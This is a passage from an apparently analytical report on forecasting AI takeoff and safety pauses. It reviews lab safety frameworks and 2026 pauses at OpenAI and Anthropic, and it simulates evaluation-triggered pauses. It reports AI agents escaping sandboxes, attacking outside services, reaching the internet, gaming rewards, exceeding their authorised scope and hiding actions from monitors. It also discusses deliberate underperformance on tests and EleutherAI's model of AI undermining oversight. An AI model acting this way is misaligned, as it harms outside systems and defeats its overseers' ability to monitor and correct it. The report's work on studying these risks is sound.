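Forecasters rarely know which side of the threshold they are on. Suppose a forecaster simplifies the range for r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* to a 60% chance that it is 1.2 and a 40% chance that it is 0.8. On average, a 20% tax then adds 4.8 months, more than the three months of a single stop. But in the likelier case, where r is 1.2, the tax adds half as much as the stop. The average is high because the tax adds so many months when r is 0.8, so the forecaster should report the two cases separately.

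Whether a proportional cost adds more time than a fixed delay can also change during one forecast, because the elasticities that Cunningham and colleagues describe need not stay constant. If the feedback keeps strengthening, a forecast that begins today might start in the left-hand column below and end further to the right.

| Cost (months added to takeoff) | r = 0.8, baseline 66.8 | r = 1.0, baseline 19.9 | r = 1.2, baseline 10.8 | r = 1.5, baseline 6.8 | What to establish first |
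|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month wait before public release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Whether research can use the model meanwhile |
| One three-month test, research continuing on the old model | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Whether discoveries made during the test become usable when it ends |
| One three-month stop in research | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Whether research really stops |
| One-month stop at each tenfold gain | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | How many models the rule covers |
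| Constant 20% tax | 9.6 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | The baseline duration and λ |
| Constant 50% tax | 34.4 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 3.5 | The baseline duration and λ |
| Tax rising with θ = 0.1 | 51.4 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 2.1 | How long the tax keeps rising |

(All cases use λ = 0.6, constant compute and an initial pace of one doubling a month.)

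## Estimating triggers and pause lengths from company frameworks and the pauses of 2026

A forecaster who includes a triggered pause has to decide what sets it off, how long it lasts and how much research continues during it. AI companies describe some triggers in their safety frameworks, the published policies that link dangerous capabilities to precautions. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic provide evidence on all three questions, and most of them began for reasons unrelated to framework thresholds.

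### What the frameworks commit companies to do

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

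A High rating only delays release, but a Critical rating can slow research. A model is Critical in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

The April 2025 text also sets a Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, at fully automated AI research. One sign of reaching it would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI commits to halting further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the running example, AI already does all the research when takeoff begins, so a company following this rule would have halted by then. The halt would change arrival dates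 but not the takeoff duration.

OpenAI judges for itself whether its safeguards are adequate, and it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A forecaster should therefore give the halt a probability below 100%.

OpenAI began changing this system in August 2026. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. By November it had a new process, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves from internal use to public release. The first review falls inside the research loop, so a forecast about OpenAI should have a lag L above zero even if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI says the new requirements slow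 its releases, but it hasn't published how long the reviews take.

Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The change came in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A takeoff model with several companies should therefore trigger Anthropic's pause only while Anthropic has a significant lead.

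The new policy relies on published goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also disclosed an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release, so rules that apply only at release would not cover it.

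The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses thresholds called critical capability levels. Before launching a model that has reached one, the company reviews a *safety case*, a documented argument that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It extended this review to large-scale internal use for the levels that concern AI research, and only that extension could lengthen takeoff.

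These written promises poorly predict which company will pause. Anthropic, for example, slowed some of its work several times in the months after it weakened its pledge.

### The pauses of 2026

The table lists actions that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in some detail. Several involve *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model practises tasks in simulated settings, called environments, and earns rewards for success.

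| Action | Trigger | Start | End | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of an RL run | Signs that the model was gaming its rewards | February | Run resumed from an earlier checkpoint | The run, with changed environments |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its RL environments | Flaws appearing faster than staff could fix them | April | About a month later | Anthropic reported no general stop to training |
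| Anthropic moves staff to security work | Its own judgement that risks were outgrowing defences | Early April | Early summer for most teams | Research, with fewer people |
| OpenAI withdraws a long-running model from internal use | Unwanted behaviour during that use | Unpublished | Several weeks before 20 July | Limited to one model |
| OpenAI pauses RL training on models meant for release | Attack on Hugging Face by its agents | After the July attack | Two weeks later | Other research and customer products |
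| OpenAI holds its largest planned RL run | The same attack, and Astra's cyber capability | By 18 August | 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic pauses cyber evaluations | Its models entered real computer systems during tests | Late July or August | By 31 August | Work outside these evaluations |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk RL environments | The same incidents | Late July or August | Mostly by 31 August | Lower-risk environments |
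| OpenAI holds back some work on Astra | Assessment that it might be Critical in cybersecurity | 7 August | Some small runs still held on 1 September | Work that met the new security rules |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 20 September | 1 October | Less capable models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Reported 28 September | Still held back on 18 November | Undisclosed |

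The withdrawn model could work on a problem for very long periods. In one test, it had to improve the training of a small language model and post the result only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the result to a public website. Earlier models had given up at that point. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), before restoring access the company turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then replayed some of the original situations and found that the new safeguards missed only low-severity misbehaviour.

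In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether it could resume. The two-week RL pause was part of this response.

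OpenAI concluded on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capability, and it required the strictest security for all work on Astra. It moved safety and alignment work first to environments that met the standard, and on 18 August a significant number of tasks were still waiting to move.

The September pause began after a model in training used an error in the settings of the internet's address system to reach the outside network. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models 11 days later. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the repaired environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet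 and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed these flaws before restarting.

The company then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI hasn't said whether its researchers can still use it, so shelving it may not have slowed capability takeoff at all.

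Anthropic's summer pauses followed three incidents in which its models gained access to real systems because an outside evaluator had left an internet connection open. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company paused cyber evaluations by outside partners, and briefly its own, until it had added several layers of protection. It also built a classifier to detect attempts to escape from training environments. Some high-risk environments stayed closed because they needed manual review or a newer version of the classifier.

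### Incidents triggered more pauses than evaluations did

Several rows of the table share a cause, so counting rows would exaggerate the evidence. Apart from Anthropic's three measures between February and April, the other eight rows come from about six episodes. Four began with an incident or unwanted behaviour: the long-running model, the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's break-ins and the September escape. Two began with an assessment of a model: the Critical finding for Astra and the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra.

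On this count, evaluations triggered two of the six pauses. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 71%, which is the 95% interval if every share was equally likely beforehand and the six episodes were independent. The earlier Anthropic measures don't fit either category because they began with routine monitoring or a management decision.

The count also makes the distinction look clearer than it is, because the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's break-ins both happened during evaluations of cyber skill. The models' actions during those evaluations caused the pauses, rather than their scores. A simulation that triggers a pause only when a score crosses a threshold would miss both.

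The existing tests also did not reveal the problems in advance. OpenAI says its pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured the long-running model's failures. Anthropic says in its later assessment of the summer break-ins that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

Evaluations might account for a larger share of pauses in future, because both companies turned their incidents into new tests. OpenAI, for example, used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack to build traps for models that try to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for the traps in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came after these changes. A forecaster who expects this learning to continue can start with a share of one third and let it rise, although tests based on old failures will still miss new kinds.

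Astra's pause also began before OpenAI had confirmed that the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI tightened its rules on 7 August, when it thought Astra might be Critical, and formally designated it Critical on 1 September. By then it considered the safeguards sufficient for release. Dating the pause from the confirmed crossing would put its start 25 days too late, after most of the work had resumed.

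### How long it takes to notice an incident

An incident can't trigger a pause until someone notices it. The Hugging Face attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a congressional inquiry letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure.

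If developers took three months to notice an incident at the start of the running example, the pause would begin with AI systems about ten times as efficient as those that caused the incident.

The delay between noticing a problem and stopping is now short. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors surface a concern, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. A separate control can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

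The monitors might still miss an incident. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified the fixes.

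### How long the pauses lasted

The two broad stops to OpenAI's frontier training lasted 11 days and two weeks. The pauses on riskier work lasted longer and are harder to measure. OpenAI's largest RL run was already on hold on 18 August and restarted on 28 August, so the hold lasted at least 10 days. If it began on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, it lasted 39 days. Anthropic's higher-risk environments stayed closed for "several weeks", and for at most 39 days if the closure started after the review began and ended by 31 August.

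Some pauses had not ended when the companies last reported on them. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, had been on hold for at least 51 days by 18 November. Averaging only the finished pauses would underestimate pause length, because the longest pauses are the most likely to be unfinished. A forecaster should use a distribution with a long upper tail, or treat the length so far of each unfinished pause as a minimum.

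The length of a pause depended more on its *exit condition*, meaning what must be true before the pause ends, than on any schedule. OpenAI restarted its largest run once the new safety and security requirements were in place. Anthropic required each reassigned team to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Most work resumed once the main safeguards were ready, and the rest waited for individual checks. A single end date therefore overstates the delay to ordinary research and understates the delay to the riskiest work.

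Pauses could become shorter during takeoff if AI does more of the repair work. OpenAI already uses agents to search for weaknesses, and it expects models to do most security work soon. But manual review might not speed up in the same way. Anthropic found that, before the incidents, human reviewers had become a bottleneck because the number of training environments was growing faster than staff could review the ones that automated checks flagged.

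A complete 11-day stop would add 0.4 months to the running example, and a two-week stop would add 0.5. The number of stops to include depends on the period used to estimate their frequency. OpenAI spent 25 of the 121 days between 20 July and 18 November in one of the two broad pauses. If progress stopped completely for the same share of takeoff, the running example would last 2.8 months longer. If the period starts on 1 January instead, the share falls to 25 of 322 days and the addition to 0.9 months. The shorter period starts with a major incident, which inflates the estimate, while the longer one includes months when the models were less capable.

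### How much research continued

None of these pauses stopped all research. The *leak* is the fraction of normal research speed that continues during a pause, and neither company has published a figure for it. In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work. But it said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so the leak was below 100%.

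A forecaster can't simply carry over the leak from 2026 to a takeoff in which AI does all the research. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Human researchers could keep working. The running example has only AI researchers, and they need tools to run experiments, so the same rule would stop almost the whole workforce unless the company could fall back on an older model.

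Suppose the older model is a tenth as efficient as the newest one. Research input falls to a tenth, and with λ = 0.6, progress slows to 0.1^0.6, or 25% of its normal pace. The leak is then 25%, and an 11-day pause delays progress by about eight days. If the company also has to stop using the older model, the leak is close to zero.

Anthropic's staff transfers are better modelled as a temporary alignment tax. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security work. Moving product engineers has little direct effect on capability research, so the researchers matter more for a takeoff forecast, but Anthropic hasn't said how many of them moved.

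### Costs that remain after a pause

OpenAI now monitors all tool-using RL training and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool-using work by Astra. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do, though the figure varies widely between tasks.

If every AI researcher in the running example needed this monitoring and total compute stayed the same, the workforce would shrink by a sixth. That would multiply takeoff duration by 1.2^0.6, or 1.12, lengthening it by about 1.2 months. The two broad pauses together would add only 0.8 months, even if research stopped completely. A forecast that includes the pauses but not the monitoring introduced in response would omit the larger delay.

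OpenAI also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. That could slow research further if the models learn less from offline copies of websites and services, but the company hasn't published an estimate.

The next table turns the record into starting values. They are judgements, and the ranges matter more than the central figures.

| Model input | Starting value | Range to test | Main weakness |
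|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pauses triggered by an evaluation | One-third | 10% to 70% | Only six episodes |
| Time from incident to discovery | One month | One day to three months | Two cases, before the new monitoring |
| Length of a broad stop | Two weeks | 10 days to six weeks | Two cases, both at OpenAI |
| Length of a hold on the riskiest work | Five weeks | 10 days to six months | Some holds haven't ended |
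| Leak when AI does all the research | 25% | 0 to 75% | No published measurement |
| Monitoring cost afterwards | 17% of AI labour | 5% to 30% | One company's estimate, varying by task |

### A small sample that depends on disclosure

The six episodes come from two companies and happened within a few months of one another. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, so one company's incident led to a pause at another. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to its incidents, and during its April freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. If companies train models in similar ways, their incidents are likely to cluster. Treating incidents as independent would then underestimate how often long quiet periods and runs of pauses occur.

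The record also depends on what companies choose to reveal, and when. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic had just insisted its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed in a post that it had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The public also first learned of the February rollback and the April freeze from that post, so a count made in mid-August would have missed all three events.

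The absence of a reported pause at another developer is therefore weak evidence that none happened. Google DeepMind, Meta or a Chinese company shouldn't be given a pause rate of zero just because it doesn't appear in the table.

Forecasters also need the probability that a serious safety failure leads to a pause. They can't estimate it from the list of pauses alone, because most failures that didn't lead to a pause are not public. In one case that did become public, Anthropic's filters against helping people build biological weapons were off for 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web. Until companies publish their failures as well as their pauses, forecasters will have to choose this probability by judgement.

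## Writing an evaluation-triggered pause as a rule in a simulation

Whether a triggered pause happens, and how long it lasts, depends on how far capabilities and safety work have progressed. A simulation therefore has to track both as takeoff proceeds, rather than add a fixed number of months. In the example below, the same rule adds nothing to a slow takeoff and nine months to a fast one.

### The state and the algorithm

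The state has three variables. S is software efficiency, as before. M, the *safety level*, is the base-10 logarithm of the highest S that existing safeguards can handle, so M = 3 means they are adequate up to S = 1,000. The *mode* is either run or pause.

In the running example, suppose that M starts at 2.5 and rises by 0.25 a month, that developers test their systems monthly, and that the rule has thresholds at S = 1,000 and S = 100,000. To continue past a threshold, a developer needs safeguards that will last until the next one. The threshold at 1,000 therefore requires an M of 5, and the threshold at 100,000 requires an M of 6, which covers the rest of takeoff. The algorithm is:

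1. Set t = 0, S = 1, M = 2.5 and mode = run. Schedule a test for t = 1 month. Make 1,000 the current threshold.
2. Move the clock forward one day.
3. If mode = run, grow S by the growth law. If mode = pause, grow S at the leak times the normal pace.
4. Add a day's safety progress to M.
5. If S has reached 1,000,000, record t and stop. If t has passed a time limit, record the run as unfinished and stop.
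6. If mode = run and a test is due, compute score = log10(S) + error, and schedule the next test for a month later.
7. If the score has reached the current threshold, compare M with the level that the threshold requires. If M is high enough, or the developer overrides the rule, make the next threshold current and repeat this step. Otherwise set mode = pause.
8. If mode = pause and the exit condition is true, set mode = run, make the next threshold current, and schedule a test for a month later.
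9. Return to step 2.

Step 8 has to move on to the next threshold, because otherwise S would still be above the old one at the next test and could trigger another pause. In step 3, updating S^(−0.1) is more accurate than updating S itself, because in the running example S^(−0.1) falls by exactly 0.0693 a month at full speed.

With no test error and no leak, the simulation runs without a pause for eight months. The test in month 8 measures S at about 3,250 and M at 4.5, so research stops until M reaches 5 in month 10. In month 12, S is about 135,000 and M is 5.5, so research stops again until month 14. Takeoff ends at 14.8 months, four months later than the baseline.

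Changing only the initial pace of software progress gives very different pauses:

| First doubling | Baseline (months) | Pause at 1,000 | Pause at 100,000 | Takeoff with the rule | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 5.4 | 6 months | 3 months | 14.4 | 9.0 |
| One month | 10.8 | 2 months | 2 months | 14.8 | 4.0 |
| Two months | 21.6 | None | None | 21.6 | 0 |

The two faster takeoffs end at almost the same time because both have to wait for M to reach 6 in month 14. Doubling the speed of capabilities research therefore saves less than half a month. In the slowest case, safety work is ahead at both thresholds.

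### How often to test

A developer who tests monthly may find that a system has gone well past a threshold. If Δ is the time between tests, S grows between them by a factor of

(1 − g0 × φ × Δ × S^φ)^(−1/φ)

With monthly tests, that factor is 2.05 at the start of the running example, 4.4 at S = 1,000 and about 12 at S = 100,000. To limit growth between tests to a doubling, developers would have to test about every 29 days at the start, every 15 days at S = 1,000 and every 9 days at S = 100,000.

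The alternative is to test after a set gain in capability. Testing at every doubling takes about twenty tests and limits the overshoot to a factor of two. But developers can't observe S directly, so they would need a proxy they can measure between tests, such as how much AI speeds up their own research.

Developers can also set the alarm below the level they consider dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a commitment to halt only after a model passes a critical threshold, because a dangerous model could then exist before anyone detects it. It recommends a credible plan for pausing earlier. With monthly tests in the running example, the alarm threshold must be about S = 270 to guarantee a pause before S = 1,000, and about S = 14,000 to guarantee one before S = 100,000. The pauses then begin at S = 765 and S = 17,600, and takeoff lasts 15.8 months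 instead of 14.8.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) instead proposes checkpoints at stages of development, such as before a model is used internally or given access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team has to present a safety case to the project's board. In the simulation, every checkpoint would set mode = pause regardless of the test score, and only a sufficient M would restart research. This would prevent a low score from letting a dangerous system through, but a mistaken safety case still could.

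### Missed and false triggers

A *missed trigger* occurs when the score stays below a threshold that S has passed, and a *false trigger* occurs when the score reaches a threshold before S does. Suppose the error in step 6 has a standard deviation of 0.3, so a typical score is off by a factor of two. In month 7, S is 765 and the chance of a false trigger is about 35%. In month 8, S is 3,250 and the chance of a missed trigger is about 4%.

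Neither mistake at the first threshold changes when takeoff ends, because M still does not reach 6 until month 14. A false trigger in month 7 makes the first pause last three months and the second last one month. A miss in month 8 that the next test corrects makes the first pause last one month and the second last three.

A miss at the last threshold does change the result. At the test in month 12, S is 135,000, close enough to the threshold of 100,000 that the chance of a miss is about 33%. After a miss, takeoff would end at 12.8 months, before the next test, and half the delay would be lost. A simulation without test errors would leave out this possibility.

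Repeating a test reduces random error but not consistent bias, which could arise if an AI deliberately underperformed every time. If every score were ten times too low, the pause at 1,000 would start a month late, the pause at 100,000 would never happen, and the rule would add one month instead of four.

### Research that continues during a pause

A pause of length L with a leak of ℓ delays research by L × (1 − ℓ). Two two-month pauses therefore delay research by four months with no leak and by three months with a leak of 25%.

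That calculation assumes both pauses end before takeoff does. With monthly tests and a 25% leak, S keeps growing during the first pause, at 1,000, and has reached 448,000 when the month 12 test triggers the second. At a quarter of normal speed, the remaining growth takes 1.2 months. Takeoff therefore ends during the second pause, at 13.2 months, and the rule adds 2.4 months instead of three.

### When the pause ends

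The simplest exit condition is elapsed time. A two-month limit would shorten the fastest case in the table above to 9.4 months, but research would resume after the pause at 1,000 with M at 4 instead of the required 5. Safeguards would then be adequate only up to S = 10,000, which S would pass within three weeks.

When a pause ends based on safety progress, its length depends on what counts as progress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises a commitment that requires the developer to specify safeguards but not to prove that they are sufficient. A forecaster could represent this by letting the pause end at a lower M than the threshold otherwise requires. If specifying safeguards lets research resume at 4.75 instead of 5, and at 5.75 instead of 6, takeoff ends one month earlier.

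AI can also speed up safety research. If M rises by 0.25 × S^κ a month, κ (kappa) measures how strongly AI speeds up that research. With κ = 0.05, safety research is twice as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start, and the rule adds only 0.7 months. With κ = 0.1, safety research accelerates as much as capabilities research, and neither pause happens. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to κ, for which there is no good estimate.

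The number of doublings per month grows as S^φ, so safety progress per doubling is 0.25 × S^(κ − φ). If κ is below φ, each doubling brings less safety progress than the last. Even if κ equals φ, safeguards gain 0.25 per doubling but need 0.30 to keep up with capabilities. The example avoids a pause at κ = 0.1 only because M starts well ahead.

During a complete pause, S is constant, so AI help stops improving. The developer can still move idle capabilities researchers to safety. If that made safety research 2.16 times as fast, the two pauses would add about 1.9 months instead of four. The 2.16 figure comes from the economist Li Gan's model, described below, under the assumption that extra computing power has diminishing returns.

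Some exit conditions are never met. Safety researchers may need to study a stronger model that the pause prevents anyone from building, or the available methods may stop improving at an M of 4.8. Such a pause lasts forever if there is no leak, but with a 25% leak the running example would still reach its end capability after 19.2 months, while still paused.

The time limit in step 5 stops these runs from continuing indefinitely. The forecaster should keep them in the results and report what share of runs didn't finish, because dropping them would make takeoff look shorter than the rule implies. If some runs never finish, the mean duration is meaningless, but the median still exists as long as more than half finish.

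### Ignoring the trigger

An override lets the developer continue despite a trigger. It can depend on the state, for example on whether a rival is close behind, or occur with a fixed probability. If the developer ignores each trigger independently with a probability of 30%, and each pause lasts two months, the rule adds 2.8 months on average.

With an exit based on safety progress, the average is 3.2 months, because only an override at the last threshold shortens takeoff. If the developer skips the pause at 1,000 and respects the one at 100,000, S reaches 100,000 two months earlier. But M still doesn't reach 6 until month 14, so the pause at 100,000 lasts four months instead of two.

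Overrides are probably not independent, since a company that ignores one trigger for competitive reasons is likely to ignore another. If a single draw decides both overrides, there is a 30% chance of no delay and a 70% chance of a four-month delay. No run has the average delay of 2.8 months, so the forecaster should report both outcomes.

### Other models in which the state controls the slowdown

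Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, replaces the switch between run and pause with a continuous adjustment. In his model, a regulator limits the monthly hazard of an AI catastrophe, and the developer goes as fast as the limit allows:

pace = (c × e^K − h) / k

Here c is the limit, K is accumulated safety knowledge, h is the hazard from operating the current model, and k is the hazard from each unit of capability gain. Adding 0.69 to K halves the hazard. If the formula gives more than the developer's full speed, the developer goes at full speed. If it gives less than zero, capability research stops, but operating the current model still exceeds the limit. The developer moves computing power freed by a slowdown to safety research.

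Gan based the numbers on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. He set the limit so that the most delayed milestone would arrive 12 months late if safety research was as productive as he assumed. The same limit caused a delay of 25 months if the research was half as productive, and 52 months if it was a quarter as productive. A fixed schedule of computing shares would cause the same delay in all three cases, but the risk would vary.

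The long delays didn't always make development safer. When safety research was a quarter as productive as assumed, the limit raised the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points compared with full speed, because the monthly hazard was lower but lasted much longer. That result assumes that full speed still carries a 75% risk when safety research is weaker. If the underlying hazards are held constant instead, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%, and the limit lowers it to 88.1%.

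Gan also tests when a single pause can keep hazard below the limit. Hazard has to stay below it before the pause, during it, and after research resumes. A pause at the start of takeoff would need to last 17 months to meet this condition, but his deadline allows 12. A pause that begins too late also fails because it can't undo an earlier breach, which is the same problem as the overshoot between monthly tests.

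The best time to pause depends on how safety research changes during takeoff. If its productivity stays constant, a 12-month pause reduces catastrophe risk most when it begins at the start of takeoff. If productivity triples by the end of takeoff and half of early safety knowledge becomes useless for later models, the best time to start is month 9.2. Pausing then cuts risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause, so waiting helps only slightly.

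Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the interests of people alive today and allows for progress in safety. For many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. In a simulation, this policy amounts to a single late threshold, where infrequent tests overshoot most in the running example.

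An AI Safety Camp project describes a regulatory version in *systems dynamics model for pausing ai* (2026). Growing capabilities cause harm, harm leads to public pressure, and pressure leads to regulation that limits capabilities. One pair of equations that matches its simplest submodel is

dC/dt = a × (C − L) and dL/dt = b × (C − L)

where C is capability and L is the strength of the limit. Subtracting them shows that the gap C − L grows at the rate a − b. If regulation responds faster than capability accelerates (b above a), growth levels off. If it responds more slowly, growth stays exponential, and if the rates are equal, growth is linear. The full model measures everything on a scale from 0 to 1 and turns sudden incidents into an average rate. The project did no sensitivity analysis, so its qualitative condition is more useful to a forecaster than its simulated dates.

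### EleutherAI's race between oversight and capability

The models described so far represent safety as something that developers build up. In a 2026 model by the research group EleutherAI, written mainly by David Johnston, AI systems can also undermine it. The model divides the AI labour that builds future AI into cooperative and *uncooperative* work. Uncooperative work makes later systems harder to oversee and tends to lead them to work uncooperatively too. EleutherAI uses the model to examine whether developers can find and fix uncooperative behaviour quickly enough to stop it from spreading.

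Its clock measures the growth of AI labour instead of calendar time. One unit passes whenever AI labour grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. With letters changed to avoid a clash with those used above, the equations are:

- q′ = γ × ((1 − O) × G / P − q)
- h′ = −h
- B′ = c × (1 − q + h/a) / P − ρB − B
- X′ = ρB − X
- V′ = c0 + v × c × q / P − V

A prime means the change per unit of the clock. Three further definitions complete the system:

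- G = k × (1 − q) + k_h × h + u × q
- O = X / (B + X + V)
- P = 1 − q + h + u × q − δ × O × G

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Uncooperative share of AI labour | Starts at 5% |
| h | Human labour relative to AI labour | Starts at 5 |
| B, X | Known misbehaviour that developers haven't fixed, and that they have | |
| V | Ways for misbehaviour to escape detection | |
| G | New uncooperative work before developers intervene | |
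| O | Share of uncooperative work that fixes intercept | Starts at about 28% |
| P | Total new production of AI labour | |
| k, k_h | Rate at which cooperative AI and humans accidentally produce uncooperative AI (*leakage*) | 0.062 |
| u | Self-reproduction of uncooperative AI relative to cooperative AI | 1 |
| γ | Speed at which new systems replace old ones | 1.75 |
| ρ | Speed at which developers fix known misbehaviour | 1.27 |
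| c, c0 | Output of monitoring work, and new failure modes that come with growth | About 1 each |
| v | Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 |
| a | AI's skill at monitoring relative to humans | 1 |
| δ | Share of intercepted work that developers discard | 0.7 |

The first equation pulls the uncooperative share q towards its share of new production. Leakage and self-reproduction increase that production, and fixes reduce it. Monitoring adds to B, fixing moves problems from B to X, and growth and deliberate evasion add to V. (EleutherAI's leakage is unrelated to the leak during a pause.)

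At the central values, q settles at about 25%, above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. It passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour matches human labour. In 35% of the simulations with varied assumptions, q stays below 10% in the long run. At the central values, developers could keep q below 10% by monitoring three times as much or by fixing known problems six times as fast.

Observed misbehaviour could also trigger a pause in the simulations. One rule would pause development if developers observe more misbehaviour than today when AI labour matches human labour. Of the runs that would trigger this pause, 29% end well anyway, compared with 60% of the others and 35% of all runs. These figures imply that the rule would miss about one in eight bad runs and pause about two-thirds of good ones. Waiting until AI labour is five times human labour would miss about 7% of bad runs and pause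 about half of good ones. EleutherAI also found that every good run had a bad counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of its own, so a clean record can't prove that development is safe.

The model contains no pause or other policy response. Takeoff speed cancels out of its equations because everything in them scales with the growth of AI labour. To represent a slowdown, EleutherAI increases the amount of safety work per unit of growth. It estimates that the slowdown in *AI 2027* cut the speed of progress tenfold and raised safety investment tenfold. Because of diminishing returns, the extra investment yields about three times as much monitoring and fixing. Combined with the slower progress, this gives developers roughly 30 times as much per unit of growth. That would keep q just above 10% even with leakage at 0.9, the rate EleutherAI infers for the scenario's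 most dangerous system.

This conversion gives the extra time only to developers, although uncooperative AI could also use it to develop ways to evade detection. Doubling the monitoring, fixing and evasion per unit of growth represents a permanent slowdown to half speed in which all three continue at the same pace as before. Solving the equations at the central values then gives a long-run q of about 9%, just below the high-risk line. The running example would last 21.6 months at half speed throughout.

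A single pause has less lasting effect in this model. If developers removed all uncooperative AI during the pause and then returned to the same practices, q would climb back towards 25%, because its long-run level at the central values doesn't depend on its starting level. A rule that only required misbehaviour to fall would let research resume without lasting protection. The exit condition should also require improvements in monitoring or fixing that continue after the pause.

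EleutherAI describes the model as a proof of concept, and several of its assumptions could affect these results. It assumes that leakage stays constant as AI improves and that fixes never affect cooperative work by mistake. It also treats all of today's misbehaviour as able to spread itself, although hardly any of it can. If only a tenth could, q would settle at about 1.5%. If opportunities for uncooperative AI to spread varied sharply over time, the share of runs that stay below 10% could fall from 35% to 20%.

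## Computing the delay that survives compute growth and rivals

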